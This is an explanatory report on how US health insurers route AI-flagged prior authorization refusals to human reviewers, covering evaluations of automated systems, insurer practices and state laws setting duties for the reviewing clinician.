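# Human review of negative AI decisions in healthcare: how it is designed, what it costs and what it changes

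## What counts as a negative decision, and why it is treated differently

Software in healthcare helps decide whether an insurer will pay for a treatment, who receives a scarce organ, and whether a scan shows disease. A negative decision is an output that ends or narrows a patient's path to care. Human review of these decisions is a safeguard against wrong refusals and missed diagnoses. Under referral for review, the software may complete positive decisions alone but passes negative ones to a human before they take effect. Under review on appeal, a human looks at a negative decision only if someone contests it.

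### One request, from the doctor's office to an answer

Amy Smith, a 57-year-old teacher from Kentucky, had a rare bile duct cancer. Specialists in Houston thought she might be a candidate for a liver transplant, which Smith called her only chance of a cure. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) that her insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas, paid for chemotherapy and then for extensive tests of whether she qualified. She had to remain stable for at least six months, with no spread beyond the liver. When her doctors gave the go-ahead, the insurer refused more than once to cover the operation. Smith won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and received her new liver in May 2026.

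Prior authorization is an insurer's requirement that a doctor get approval for a treatment before giving it, if the insurer is to pay. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (the public insurance program for people with low incomes), describes the usual steps in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026). The doctor's office sends the insurer clinical and administrative details about the patient, and the insurer compares them with its rules. If they show that the patient needs the treatment, the insurer approves the request. If they don't, the insurer can ask for more documents, approve less than the doctor requested, or refuse the request.

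A health plan may refuse a request for administrative reasons, because it does not cover the service, the clinic is outside its network, or the form is incomplete. It may also refuse for clinical reasons, because the request does not meet its criteria for medical necessity. A partial refusal is also a negative decision. If a doctor asks for twenty therapy sessions and the plan approves eight, US rules generally treat that as an "adverse determination", as they would a full refusal.

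In 2025 the median response to a standard prior authorization request took about a day, although federal rules then allowed two weeks or slightly more, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. The median doesn't show how long the slower cases took. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or drug in the past two years.

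Prior authorization is one part of utilization review, the wider process in which an insurer assesses whether care is medically necessary. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) divides utilization review by timing: approval before treatment, checks during treatment on whether the patient still needs it, and decisions about claims after treatment. Insurers can use software at any of these stages. In prior authorization, software can take over the comparison between the request and the answer, and the question of a human reviewer arises at this step.

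### Refusals and rule-out results

Smith's case was a refusal, a negative decision that withholds something a patient has requested or needs. Denial of insurance cover is the everyday example. When a program ranks patients for a donated kidney, putting one person first also means refusing another. The same is true when a score determines who gets a hospital's last ventilator.

A rule-out result is also a negative decision. Software reads a mammogram and finds nothing suspicious, and the woman goes home until her next screening invitation. No one has refused her anything she asked for, but her care stops there, as Smith's did. If the software missed a tumor, she goes without the biopsy she needed.

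Both kinds of negative decision stop further care, so there may be no later appointment at which anyone could notice a mistake. After a positive decision, a surgeon examines the patient or a radiologist orders a second image, and either may notice that something is wrong with the decision.

Patients can feel very differently about an insurer's refusal and a clear scan. A clear scan is good news to someone at a routine screening, but it can disappoint a man who has had headaches for a year and still has no explanation for them. Refusals are mostly unwelcome, although some spare a patient an operation that would not have helped. Evidence on how people react to an insurer's refusal is therefore a poor guide to how they would react to a clear scan.

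A wrong negative is a negative decision that should have been positive by the standard that applies to the case. For a scan, the standard is whether the disease was present, which doctors may learn only years later. For a donated kidney, it is the allocation rules. For an insurance request, it is what the plan covers and how it defines medical necessity, so an insurer can refuse a treatment that would have helped without making an error by that standard.

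A refusal that is reversed on appeal was not necessarily wrong when it was made. KFF points out that the original request may have deserved approval, or it may have lacked the right documents. In the second case, the insurer's decision was correct based on the file, even though the patient qualified for the care. Counting every reversal as an error treats the two cases as the same.

### The case for checking only the negatives

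Every prior authorization request begins with a clinician who thinks the patient should have the treatment. Approval by software is consistent with that clinician's judgment, but a refusal without human review overrides the only human judgment made in the case. This is a good reason to have the insurer's reviewer check refusals, whatever the software's error rate.

Denials can also harm the patient. *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (Carroll, 2025), a slide presentation from the American Medical Association, cites a KFF survey of patients whose insurers had denied claims, in which 26% reported significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care and 24% reported a decline in health. These figures are self-reported and include patients whose insurers applied the plan's rules correctly, so they don't show how much of the harm came from mistakes. MACPAC cites a federal inspector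 general's report which found that some Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that deliver Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65) had incorrectly denied requests, which may have prevented or delayed necessary care.

Wrong negative decisions are also hard to detect. EIN Presswire's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* gives KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. About 3.6 million denials were never contested. The 80.7% rate can't be applied to them, since people presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. Some were probably wrong, but without a second review nobody knows how many. The problem is worse with a negative scan, because a patient who has just heard good news has no reason to appeal.

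Insurers also have a financial motive to look for wrong approvals, because they pay for them. Wrong refusals cost them much less. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, note that the costs of appealing fall largely on hospitals and doctors, while the savings from denials go to insurers and to whoever buys the insurance.

Insurers deny only a minority of requests. KFF found that the largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 14% in Medicaid plans run by private companies, and 18% on the federal marketplace, where people buy their own cover. A reviewer who sees only proposed refusals can therefore skip most requests. In screening, by contrast, most people who attend are healthy, so having a human review every negative result means reviewing nearly every case.

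### What one-sided review leaves alone

The table below sorts decisions by whether they are positive or negative and right or wrong, and shows which design involves a human in each type. Full human handling, which automation replaces, covers all four types.

| | The decision is right | The decision is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive decision | The patient proceeds to appropriate care. Human looks: under neither design. | The patient proceeds to unneeded care, or takes a scarce resource from someone else. Human looks: under neither design. |
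| Negative decision | The patient correctly goes no further. Human looks: always under referral for review; under review on appeal, only if someone contests. | The patient misses care that the standard allows. Human looks: always under referral for review; under review on appeal, only if someone contests. |

A system can be designed to send refusals to a human reviewer, but it can't send only the wrong ones, because nobody knows in advance which those are. The reviewer has to read the correct refusals too, which accounts for much of the cost of referral.

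Wrong positive decisions, shown in the top right cell, also do harm. They can expose a patient to the risks of an unnecessary operation or use up money that could have paid for someone else's treatment. Insurers defend prior authorization on this ground. The Los Angeles Times gives an estimate of as much as $100 billion a year for the cost of overtreatment in the United States, and MACPAC quotes estimates of all wasteful health spending that run from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion. These figures don't measure how much waste prior authorization prevents. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) credits the practice with some successes, such as steering patients to cheaper treatments and reducing the overuse of some items, but also links it to delayed care and worse health. Weinreb and Landon also think that denials may discourage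 low-value care, but their data on 234 million claims from 2019 did not include the reasons for denials, so they could not tell useful denials from useless ones.

Reviewing only negative decisions also shifts the results toward approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software handles 1,000 requests, wrongly approves 40 and wrongly refuses 30. A perfect reviewer of the refusals would correct all 30 wrong refusals but leave the 40 wrong approvals in place. A good but imperfect reviewer would also overturn a few correct refusals, adding to the wrong approvals. An insurer that finds reviewers expensive can also set its software to approve more readily, which reduces the number of reviews but adds wrong approvals that no reviewer will see.

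How much this matters depends on what follows a "yes". In cancer screening, a positive result normally leads to more tests, which expose most false alarms, though they cause some worry and perhaps involve a biopsy. In insurance, at least a doctor wanted the treatment, though that doctor may also earn money from giving it. The objection is strongest for organs and ventilators, because giving one to the wrong patient denies it to someone who should have had it. For scarce resources like these, checking only the negative decisions makes little sense unless the reviewer can see more than the refused patient's file and compare the patients.

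### How much AI health insurers use

*Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 78 of the 93 companies that responded, or 84%, used AI. This is the figure that comes up most often. The report is from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators set common standards. Sixteen states used their legal powers to require large insurers to answer the survey between late 2024 and January 2025.

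In the survey, a company counted as using AI if it did so in any one of ten areas of business, including marketing, fraud detection and pricing. The definition of AI included generalized linear models, a statistical technique that is decades old. It excluded programs that follow fixed if-then rules, which are the tools MACPAC found most often when it interviewed state agencies and insurers about Medicaid. The survey covered only student plans and the major medical insurance that companies sell to individuals and employers. It did not cover Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans, which are the subject of much of the controversy.

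The numbers for prior authorization are much smaller. Of the 76 companies that sold individual plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 of them had it in live use. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI for denials, and four of them had it in live use. The survey's summary gives the share of companies that "use AI for denying prior authorizations" as 12%, but that counts all nine; the four with live systems make up about 5%. The answers don't show whether a human made the final decision at those four companies.

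Even the number of live systems is uncertain. The same results show only 18 companies with AI in live use for prior authorization across their whole business, which is hard to reconcile with 29 in individual plans alone. The regulators' covering memo, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives 29%, excluding companies for which the question did not apply. Mello and colleagues give 37% from the same survey. The data support only a rough estimate of between a fifth and two-fifths of these insurers. By comparison, 42 companies had live AI for detecting fraud, which fits the suspicion that insurers put more effort into finding improper payments than improper refusals.

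All of this describes the winter of 2024–25, and use has almost certainly grown since. Rosanes, in *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it*, reports a survey from summer 2026 in which 97% of respondents from insurers said their organizations were piloting or using AI. The survey reached only 70 executives, about 30 of them from insurers, and Cotiviti, one of its two publishers, sells technology to health plans. It also counted pilots, so the difference between 84% and 97% doesn't measure growth.

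Little is known about whether the spread of AI has led to more denials. MACPAC cites a Senate investigation of a Medicare Advantage plan whose denial rate for post-acute care, such as a stay in a rehabilitation facility, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 as the plan brought in automation. The timing suggests a link, but the plan may have changed other things in those two years. MACPAC found no study comparing rates of denial, or of wrongful denial, with and without automation. Insurers have records that could settle the question, but Michelle Mello complains in Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* that they have not shared them.

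## How a refusal is routed to a human reviewer

Most US health plans that automate prior authorization use referral for review, so their software cannot refuse a request by itself, according to public information that MACPAC cites. A request goes through several steps before anyone can refuse it, and software is now used in nearly all of them.

### From the doctor's fax to the insurer's letter

The request arrives as a form with the patient's records, often by fax. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes files that run to hundreds of pages, in which the relevant facts may be in a progress note, an imaging report or a referral letter. Staff must also index the pages, check the patient's eligibility and confirm that the request is valid. Some states told MACPAC that they use generative AI for tasks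 like this, such as making faxes searchable and turning free text into structured data.

The next step is to compare the facts with the criteria in the insurer's coverage policy. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated healthcare paperwork, insurer-side cases involve 0 to 50 clinical criteria, with a mean of 9.2. Complex surgical policies have the most, and cases with none involve only routing, which needs no clinical judgment. The file must contain the right kind of document, and the document's content must meet the policy's minimum.

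Some programs make this comparison by following explicit rules. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026), a prompt turns the text of a policy into rules that a computer can run. One rule marks a remote consultation as covered if it takes place live, with audio and video, while the patient is at home. When a request matches a rule, the program passes the relevant facts to a human reviewer.

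Other programs learn from past claims to predict what the insurer would decide, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* explains. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, has used both kinds, according to a 2024 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Its "rules engine" approves requests that meet fixed criteria, and its predictive model approves those the company would probably approve based on past experience. Someone can find a mistake in a written rule by reading it, whereas a predictive model carries forward the insurer's past decisions. Mello and colleagues warn that AI tools can reinforce unjust patterns of denial in this way.

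The software then approves the request or sends it on for human review. UnitedHealthcare called these outcomes "auto approved" and "force pended". The states and insurers that MACPAC interviewed described much the same arrangement, except that one state's system automatically denies requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information, and sends them back to the doctor's office to be resubmitted.

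Everything else goes to a clinician, usually a nurse or doctor, sometimes a pharmacist if the request is for a drug. The clinician checks the file against the policy and decides, and the insurer sends a notice of the decision. A federal rule that takes effect in stages over 2026 and 2027 requires Medicaid, Medicare Advantage and marketplace plans to give the doctor a specific reason for any refusal.

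Much of the wording in these notices comes from templates. In 2019 a medical director at Humana, another large insurer, wanted the company's templates to include the criteria for long-term acute care hospitals because they were "the biggest reasons we are able to uphold a denial on appeal". The Senate subcommittee found that the edits generally made the letters easier to understand and stated the federal criteria accurately, so they could help patients understand a refusal as well as helping Humana defend it.

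### Anterior's approve-or-escalate system

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane evaluate a system built by their employer, Anterior. Their evaluation is still worth examining closely because, as Mello and colleagues point out, many insurers do not document how accurate their models are.

The system takes in the patient's records and the insurer's guideline. It combines large language models with an explicit logical structure, which the company calls "symbolic scaffolds", and recommends either approval or escalation to a human, never denial. It gives no probability, so the recommendation alone does not show whether a case narrowly missed approval or fell far short.

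The evaluation used 7,166 real requests under 27 guidelines, five of which accounted for 63% of the cases. Registered nurses trained in utilization review examined every request, using the same records and guidelines as the software. Like the software, they could only approve a request or escalate it. Selvaraj and colleagues treated the nurse's choice as the correct answer.

| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated |
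| --- | --- | --- |
| Software recommended approval | 2,901 (40.5%) | 230 (3.2%) |
| Software recommended escalation | 203 (2.8%) | 3,832 (53.5%) |

The software's decisions matched the nurses' in 94% of cases. The software would have left 56% of this mix of requests for a person to handle. In 203 cases, it would have sent a request to a review that the nurse thought unnecessary. In 230 cases, about 7% of its approvals, it would have approved a request that the nurse wanted someone to examine further.

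These figures don't show how often patients were wrongly refused. The 94% is best read as agreement with the first stage of human review, and a request escalated at that stage has not yet been refused. A doctor may have approved many of the 3,832 requests that both the software and the nurse escalated, but Selvaraj and colleagues do not report how those cases ended. They also don't say whether the nurses knew the software's recommendation when they decided. If the nurses did, some of the agreement may be deference.

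The paper mainly tests whether the system makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. It compares error rates rather than approval rates, because medical guidelines can legitimately differ by age and sex. It treats a gap of less than five percentage points as too small to matter in practice, a threshold set in advance.

The measured gaps were small. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the rates for patients aged 22 to 50 and for older patients were also 5.8% and 6.3%. The rate was 5.9% for people with Medicaid or marketplace plans, which the study used as a marker of lower socioeconomic status, and 5.7% for those with commercial or employer plans. The result for race was inconclusive. Only 920 files contained usable information on race, and after adjustment for the different guidelines, the data could not rule out a gap of more than five percentage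 points.

This test is easier to pass than it looks. Its tolerance is wide for a system that errs in 6% of cases, so a group with a 10% error rate could pass alongside one at 6%. The error rate also combines false approvals and unnecessary escalations, which affect patients very differently. If one group's errors were mostly unnecessary escalations and another's were mostly false approvals, their error rates could match even though the first group faced more delays.

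### Choices in the design of the review

Anterior's software escalates every request it does not recommend for approval. An insurer could instead refer only the uncertain cases and let the software refuse requests it scores as very unlikely to qualify. This would save more staff time, but patients would receive confident but mistaken refusals that no one had reviewed, and US law restricts the practice for decisions about medical necessity. It would also require reliable probabilities, which Anterior's system does not produce. The automatic administrative denials in one state come closest to this design, but they carry less risk because a missing document is easy to verify and the doctor can send it again.

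Reviewing a random sample of refusals is cheaper still. This is a good way to monitor the software because it gives a fair estimate of how often it is wrong. But it protects patients poorly, since an insurer that reviews 5% of refusals leaves about 95% of the wrongly refused patients without a review.

Insurers also choose whether the reviewer sees the software's conclusion. Reviewers who issued denials at CVS could see it, although the company told the Senate subcommittee that it did not direct them to read or rely on the software's notes. UnitedHealthcare adopted a tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, that points the clinician to important evidence in the file. The company's meeting minutes describe it as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial". In internal testing, the tool cut six to ten minutes from each review.

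Even when its verdict is hidden, the software still influences reviewers if it chooses which pages they read first. MACPAC warns that the way an insurer presents a case can bias reviewers toward agreeing with the machine. In early tests of UnitedHealthcare's automatic authorization model, cases took less time and clinicians denied more of them, according to company minutes from April 2021. The company attributed the extra denials to evidence against the treatment that the original review had missed. The higher denial rate doesn't show whether decisions became more accurate or the tool was better at finding reasons to refuse than reasons to approve. A stricter design would have reviewers record their own judgment before they see anything from the software, but it would save much less time.

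Insurers also have to decide whether a nurse or a doctor reviews a request first. EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that reviews requests for other insurers, has a team of nurses and doctors, but only a doctor can issue a final denial, according to a 2024 ProPublica investigation. Nurses cost less than doctors and can approve the straightforward cases. But when a nurse goes first, the doctor receives a request that neither the software nor the nurse has approved, so refusal may look like the natural outcome.

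Performance targets can add to this effect. In January 2022 a senior CVS employee listed the "MD referral rate", the share of requests sent to doctors, among the year's goals. The reply described reducing only "unnecessary" referrals, but the Senate subcommittee interpreted it as tying success to how often doctors denied the cases they received, and thought this could increase the pressure on them to refuse.

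Cases sent straight to a doctor skip the nurse's screening but may still not be read carefully. Gail Miller, a specialist in maternal-fetal medicine, took a job at EviCore in 2018 and left after nine months. ProPublica reports that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes, and that she often reviewed requests from outside her specialty.

The last choice is whether anyone checks the approvals. Anterior's 230 false approvals were found only because nurses had looked at every case. CVS made a similar count when it used past requests to test a model for approving hospital and nursing facility admissions. It counted a "mistake" whenever the model would have approved a request that CVS staff thought the company should have denied.

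CVS tried the model at two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. The setting meant to maximize savings had a mistake rate of 1.5%, and the company estimated that it would save about $3.6 million. The setting meant to maximize automatic approvals had a mistake rate of 2.1%, and the company estimated that it would lose more than $400,000. CVS did not use the model until 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities, but the Senate subcommittee concluded that the company was calibrating its automation to avoid approving cases it wanted to deny. Checking approvals is sensible, but an insurer that checks only approvals will find only the mistakes that cost it money, and will adjust its software to reduce those.

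### The dispute over whether AI denies care

Wayne DeVeydt, the chief financial officer of UnitedHealth Group, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine approvals or denials, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. His claim about approvals is hard to reconcile with the automatic approvals that many insurers advertise. Aetna makes the narrower claim that it never automates denials for lack of medical necessity. Cigna told ProPublica that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care and reduce the administrative burden on providers".

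Stacie Sutter accepts that the insurers' statements about denials are technically true. She is an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she also has an interest in the dispute. TechTarget reports her objection that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". If the software approves a request, no reviewer will refuse it, but every other request goes to someone who can refuse it.

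For example, former EviCore employees told ProPublica that the company's algorithm, which some insiders called "the dial", scores each request by its chance of approval. The company can send every request that scores below 75% to a reviewer, or every request below 95%. A request that scores 80% is approved immediately under the lower setting but goes to a reviewer under the higher one. More reviews lead to more denials, and one former account executive explained that human reviewers pick up gray areas that the algorithm might miss.

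This objection is less serious if a person would otherwise have reviewed every request, because automatic approval can then only reduce the number of patients at risk of refusal. Insurers can fairly say so, but their argument is weaker if automation leads them to require authorization for more treatments, because some of those patients would otherwise have faced no review. Mello and colleagues mention the fear that cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process". In January 2019, CVS expected 16% more requests that year in the division that included its Medicare Advantage plans, and planned to have 9% fewer staff to review them. According to the Senate subcommittee, CVS's work on automation made this possible.

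The objection is also stronger when the insurer selects cases for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. Former EviCore employees said that the company sent more requests to review when it was not saving its clients enough money, and could send fewer when doctors or employers complained. The model UnitedHealthcare considered in 2021 gave weight to how often the company already denied a service, its potential for fraud and waste, and the money the company could save by approving requests without human labor. Two patients with equally good cases can therefore face different odds of refusal, although these may be reasonable ways to use a limited number of reviewers.

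Insurers say that a clinician makes the final decision. They argue that the software only sorts requests and that a second look won't harm a patient who qualifies. EviCore's owner also says that the teams who develop its algorithms work separately from its reviewers. This argument is sound if reviewers are free to disagree with the software and have time to read the file.

There is some evidence that reviewers were not always free to depart from an algorithm's recommendations. The Senate subcommittee cites press reports that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals requiring reviewers to keep closely to them. It also describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019. An algorithm from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought the following year, projected that the patient would need 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further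 coverage on the 17th day. A reviewer might have reached the same date independently, though the patient's family would have reason to doubt it, and one case can't establish a pattern.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled between 2020 and 2022. Company documents and public statements indicate that only human reviewers could issue final denials throughout that period, so requiring a human decision did not prevent the increase, whatever caused it.

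### What a single diagnosis code leaves out

Software can also affect a decision by discarding information before the reviewer opens the file. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient who comes to an emergency department with chest discomfort. An AI tool reports that acid reflux is the most likely cause, with a probability of 52%. The doctor asks the insurer to pay for a CT scan of the blood vessels to rule out something worse. Suppose the insurer covers the scan if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%.

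That risk is the sum of *qᵢrᵢ* over all possible causes, where *qᵢ* is the probability of cause *i* and *rᵢ* is the risk for a patient who has it. All the numbers in the example are invented.

| Possible cause | Probability | 30-day risk if this is the cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
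| Acute coronary syndrome (a blocked or narrowed heart artery) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

The patient's risk is 5.57%, well above the insurer's threshold, so the insurer should approve the scan. But the request for authorization carries a diagnosis code, which doesn't include probabilities. If the doctor's office enters the code for reflux and the insurer's program uses only that code, the program applies the 0.1% risk for patients known to have reflux and refuses the scan. The AI tool was right that reflux was the most likely cause, and the program applied its rule correctly, but the refusal is wrong because the code left out the 30% chance of a dangerous cause.

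Sending part of the list can be just as misleading. If the request includes only reflux and muscle pain, and the insurer's program rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, the risk again comes out at 0.1%. If it includes only the three dangerous causes, the risk comes out at about 18%. To fix this, Humpherys and Jones suggest reporting how much probability the list leaves out. If the insurer knows that the unlisted causes have a combined probability of 30% and carry risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the patient's risk is between 3.1% and 15.1% and approve the scan without the full list.

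Complete information does not help if the rule uses the wrong criterion. An insurer that pays for the scan only when a dangerous cause is more likely than not would refuse this patient, whose chance of having one is 30%. Few doctors would accept that standard for a test that could find a torn aorta.

The calculation gives the right risk only if the AI tool's probabilities are accurate and the details of the case do not change how dangerous each cause is for this patient. Real requests usually include medical records as well as a code, so whether the reviewer overturns the refusal in the example depends on what the reviewer receives. A doctor who reads the emergency department's notes would probably see why a colleague wanted the scan, but one who sees only a code for reflux and a rule against the scan has little reason to overturn the refusal.

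## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Suppose an insurer's software doesn't approve a request for back surgery and passes it to a doctor on the insurer's staff. The doctor sees that the software marked two criteria as unmet and signs the refusal after five seconds, without opening the medical records. A human made the decision, as insurers promise, but whether the refusal was lawful depends on the wording of the state's statute and on who pays for the patient's insurance.

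Few federal standards specifically address AI in coverage decisions, according to KFF, so state legislatures have written most of the rules. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, complains in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state legislation he has seen requires a human to sign off on the software's proposal but doesn't specify what that means. He is right about several of these laws, but a few are stricter than he suggests about doctors who sign off after five seconds.

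### Ten state laws, from weaker wording to stronger

The table sorts ten states by the strongest duty each law places on the person who reviews a refusal. A clinical peer is, roughly, a clinician in the same or a similar specialty as the one who made the request, though definitions vary. Iowa appears twice because its law takes effect in two stages. The last column is based only on the wording of each statute, which a court could read more strictly.

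| Duty | State | What the law requires | Takes effect | Does a five-second signature comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI may not be the sole basis | Indiana | Human review only when an insurer cuts the payment on a claim; for refused requests, disclosure of AI use | July 1, 2026 | Yes |
| | Iowa, first stage | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | July 1, 2026 | Probably |
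| A qualified person must decide | Nebraska | A physician refuses, or a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | Signed June 4, 2025; standard request forms from January 1, 2026 | Probably |
| | Texas | No automated system may make a refusal "wholly or partly" | September 1, 2025, for plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026 | Probably |
| | California | A competent clinician considers the request, the history and the patient's circumstances | January 1, 2025 | No |
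| | Washington | A licensed clinician evaluates the same three things | June 11, 2026 | No |
| A clinical peer must take part | Maryland | A physician in the specialty of the treatment refuses, alone or on a panel | October 1, 2025 (AI rules) | Probably |
| | Iowa, second stage | A physician or peer in a similar specialty refuses and signs the reasons | January 1, 2027 | Probably, if the reasons are specific |
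| | Georgia | A clinical peer participates in the review, and AI may not supersede the peer's judgment | January 1, 2027 | Unclear |
| Independent judgment | Arizona | The medical director reviews each refusal individually and exercises independent medical judgment | July 1, 2026 | No |
| | Utah | A reviewer with relevant knowledge exercises independent medical judgment | January 1, 2027 | No, with one exception |

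A rule that AI may not be the "sole basis" for a denial gives patients little protection, because a doctor's signature may count as a second basis. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* sets no other limit on AI until the end of 2026. An insurer could argue that the back surgery refusal rested on both the software's finding and the doctor's agreement with it. A regulator could reply that the doctor's agreement adds nothing if the doctor didn't read the finding. That is a good reply, but the regulator would have to prove that the doctor read nothing.

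Indiana's law is even weaker. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) requires human review for downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one on the bill. The reviewer can be any employee or contractor and needs no clinical training, but must review the patient's medical record. For refused requests, the act only requires insurers to disclose when they use AI to make an adverse determination, which seems to imply that AI can make one.

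The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) also contains a sole-basis clause, but separately requires a physician with suitable training to make the denial. It bars insurers from rewarding or penalizing reviewers for the number of denials they issue or uphold. This addresses one of the pressures the Senate subcommittee worried about at CVS. The ban wouldn't stop an employer from demanding 15 decisions an hour, since a speed target applies to approvals and denials alike.

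Texas regulated the software more than the reviewer. An earlier version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would have barred insurers from using an automated system even to suggest a refusal or help make one. Legislators dropped those words from the final act, presumably to allow recommendations, but kept the ban on software that makes a refusal "wholly or partly". If software recommends refusing and a doctor agrees within seconds, the software has arguably made part of the decision. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) interprets the law as requiring a trained and qualified human to make the determination, and a doctor who agrees that quickly may well meet that requirement. A system like Anterior's avoids the problem because it never recommends refusal.

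The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) is more demanding because it lists what the reviewer has to look at. A licensed clinician "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, so a doctor who never opened the records has not met the requirement. A list like this is a better test than a job title, because an investigator can ask the reviewer what the history contained. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports that Washington's new law has nearly the same list.

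Maryland's law focuses on the reviewer's qualifications. The state's insurance code, as FindLaw reproduces it, generally requires a physician who is board certified or eligible in the specialty of the treatment and knows the treatment from clinical experience, or a panel that includes such a physician. Gail Miller said she often reviewed cases outside her specialty at EviCore. Under Maryland's rule, an insurer could not rely on a lone reviewer working outside their specialty. The AI rules that the Maryland General Assembly (2025) added don't require the specialist to read anything in particular.

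Maryland's and California's laws both forbid software to "delay" care as well as to deny it. Maryland's wording, as given by CounselStack, doesn't mention medical necessity. The legislatures are very unlikely to have meant to ban referral for human review, because both states require a clinician to make the refusals. Read literally, though, the laws would ban it, since a request that waits for a doctor takes longer than one the software approves at once.

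Georgia's law requires a clinical peer to participate in the review. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) summarizes it as requiring review and approval by a licensed clinician. A signature might count as participation. But the law also bars AI from superseding the peer's judgment, and a patient's lawyer could argue that a doctor who signed without reading anything made no judgment and let the AI decide.

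The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". An earlier version would have barred insurers from using AI to deny claims, but the final law does not mention AI. The duty is the same whether the recommendation comes from software, a nurse or an outside company. This is sensible, since a doctor can approve a nurse's recommendation without scrutiny as easily as a program's.

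The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) uses this language but adds an exception. A reviewer who doesn't know the patient's disease may consult a specialist who does, and the duty of independent judgment then appears not to apply. The reviewer still may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

A reviewer can exercise independent judgment after seeing the software's conclusion, and neither Arizona nor Utah requires reviewers to record their own view first. A doctor who always agrees with the software may be deferring to it or may think it is right, and the statutes provide no way to tell which.

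Other states have similar laws. KFF reports that Illinois requires a clinical peer to make refusals. Alabama's law, enacted in April 2026, requires a clinician to weigh any AI recommendation against the patient's circumstances and the treating clinician's advice, according to Mondaq. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* also requires insurers to certify their AI to the state every year. Almost all of these laws cover only decisions about medical necessity. If an insurer uses software to refuse surgery because the plan excludes it or the form is incomplete, these laws may not require human review.

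### Records that would expose a five-second refusal

A duty to read the file is hard to enforce if nobody can check whether the doctor read it. None of the ten states appears to make insurers record how long a reviewer had a file open. Utah comes closest by requiring insurers to report the average and median time between receiving a request and deciding it, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the file.

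Several states instead require disclosure of the reviewer's name. In California, the refusal sent to the requesting doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible for it. A surgeon can then call and ask which part of the patient's history ruled out the operation, and a reviewer who never opened the file will struggle to answer. From 2027, Iowa will require a signed statement of the specific reasons and, if the requesting clinician wants one, a consultation within seven business days. Templates can supply specific reasons, as Humana's did, so a conversation is probably a better check than a written statement.

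Arizona, by contrast, dropped its signature requirement in September 2025. Its medical directors used to sign each written denial, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that insurers must still keep internal records of the medical director responsible. A regulator could use these records to count each director's denials. If one director were responsible for 400 in an eight-hour day, that would leave 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks. The count would show that the director could not have read long files in most of them, though not which denials were careless.

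Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI, and the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), as introduced, called for quarterly reports on whether a software tool was used in adverse decisions. These figures don't show what the doctor did.

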